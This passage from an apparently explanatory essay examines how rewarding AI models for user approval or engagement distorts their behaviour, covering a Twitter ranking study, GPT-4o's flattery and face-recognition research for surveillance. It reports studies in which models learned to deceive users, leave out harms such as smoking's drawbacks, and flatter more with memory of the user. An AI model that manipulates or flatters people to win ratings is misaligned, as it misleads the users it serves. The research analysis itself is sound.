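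The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than the latest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. When asked whether they wanted to see posts like these, people rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts lower, by 0.18. Engagement was thus a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general but a bad one for politics, where anger holds attention.

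When the researchers instead ranked each person's posts by what that person said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less hostile, largely because people had asked for fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by considered survey answers still rewards a form of approval. When the researchers broke ties between equally preferred posts in favour of the less hostile one, the feed became less hostile without showing people more posts from their own side.

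The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study covered only one point in time. Other researchers changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on political hostility. The Twitter results are therefore better evidence about the choice of objective than about its lasting effects on society.

### What developers learn by watching real use

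The same cases also give some support for wider access to behavioural data. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery, which the company recognised after two days of real use. Meta discovered from live conversations that its model was answering Hindi speakers in English. It collected the failures, corrected the reward model's preference for English, and reduced the error rate from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. It also more than halved the number of replies that repeated endlessly.

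No team could have written tests for all of this in advance, because hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot in ways its developers have never thought of. Records of what goes wrong are valuable for alignment as well as capability. But in these cases the developers used the records to find a fault, decided for themselves that it was a fault, and then changed the training. They did not make users' reactions the training objective. Finding faults this way also takes much less data than training on users' reactions, since a few hundred examples can show that a model answers in the wrong language.

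OpenAI's own remedy, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, could work well. Suppose the man with the savings rates the advice again a year later, after the restaurant has closed, and gives the flattering reply 0.3 and the candid one 0.8. The rewards become 0.2 + 0.1w and 0.7 + 0.1w, so the candid reply has the higher reward at every value of w. The later rating changes the approval scores themselves, which collecting more immediate ratings could not do.

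Such ratings are hard to get. Most people won't remember the conversation, and many outcomes have nothing to do with the advice. The developer also has to connect what a person said last year with what has happened to them since, which may require closer tracking than counting clicks. The developer could instead recruit volunteers who agree to be asked again. Return visits are easier to count, and Chai's chatbot was good at producing them, but people also return to bad habits, so a return visit doesn't show that the advice helped.

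A model may also influence the rating a user gives later. In one setting studied by Williams and colleagues, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but this was too unstable to increase the harm. They expect better methods to make manipulation over longer periods more effective.

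### When the aim is to watch people

In all these examples, the reward was a poor measure of what the developer wanted. Face recognition is different because the training objective is usually very close to the system's purpose. Training rewards the model for matching two pictures of the same person and for telling different people apart, which is what a police force buys it to do.

Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) investigated in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* how much of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, serves such purposes. They collected more than 19,000 papers from a leading conference, published from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They read 100 of each closely and found that 90% described technology for extracting data about people. In 68% the target was human bodies or body parts, such as faces, and only 1% dealt solely with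 things other than people. According to Nature Asia, the version later published in *Nature* gives 90% for the papers and 86% for the patents.

The researchers then searched all the patents for words that indicate surveillance. Of the 1990s papers cited in any patent, half were cited in a surveillance patent, compared with 79% for papers from the 2010s. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* points out that the same field also contributes to driverless cars, robotics and climate models.

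These figures probably overstate how much of the research exists for surveillance. A driverless car has to detect pedestrians, and the study counts that as extracting data about people. It also counts images of homes, offices and roads. A patent may mention surveillance in a long list of possible uses, and an inventor may cite a paper without relying on it. But the researchers' evidence comes from what the papers and patents openly describe, so it is hard to argue that watching people is an accidental use that outsiders found later.

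A system that helps the police track Uyghurs does what its developer and customer intended, so this harm does not come from a failure in training. The system is still misaligned with what society has good reason to want, and the remedy is to restrict its use or refuse to build it. The GPT-4o update, by contrast, made the model flatter users, which OpenAI did not want and could fix by changing the training.

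Chai falls between the two. The company wanted longer conversations and got them, so the model matched its developer's aim. Whether it was aligned with its users depends on how they would later judge the time they spent talking to it.

### Which harms come from surveillance

Two of the experiments involved no watching, which helps separate the effect of watching people from the effect of the reward. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and El and Zou trained on the choices of a simulated audience. Both still produced models that deceived people. Paid raters who knowingly provide feedback can have the same influence. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work by Mrinank Sharma and others, which found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. As with text, consent does not change what a model learns from the ratings.

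The direction of the harm therefore depends mainly on the choice of reward. Surveillance can make the harm worse by giving the model information about the person whose approval it is trained to win. Paid raters are usually anonymous, so a model can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general, but a user's history lets it learn what works on that user. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Users often reveal this kind of information voluntarily, so a ban on covert tracking would reduce the danger without removing it.

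Shapira and colleagues suggest another reason ratings from users could be worse than ratings from strangers. When a question contains a mistake, the person who asked it may believe the mistake and reward the model for repeating it. They expect models trained on such ratings to be more sycophantic, but they have not tested this. If they are right, a company could use its users' questions but have other people rate the answers.

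Easy access to behavioural data also affects which reward a developer chooses. Users' reactions show whether they approve of an answer and cost a company almost nothing to collect once it has the users, while a doctor or an accountant who can judge the answer's quality has to be paid. A law that makes reactions easier to collect widens this difference in cost, which may tempt developers to give approval more weight. A strict privacy law would weaken that temptation, but developers under either kind of law would still have to pay experts to judge quality.
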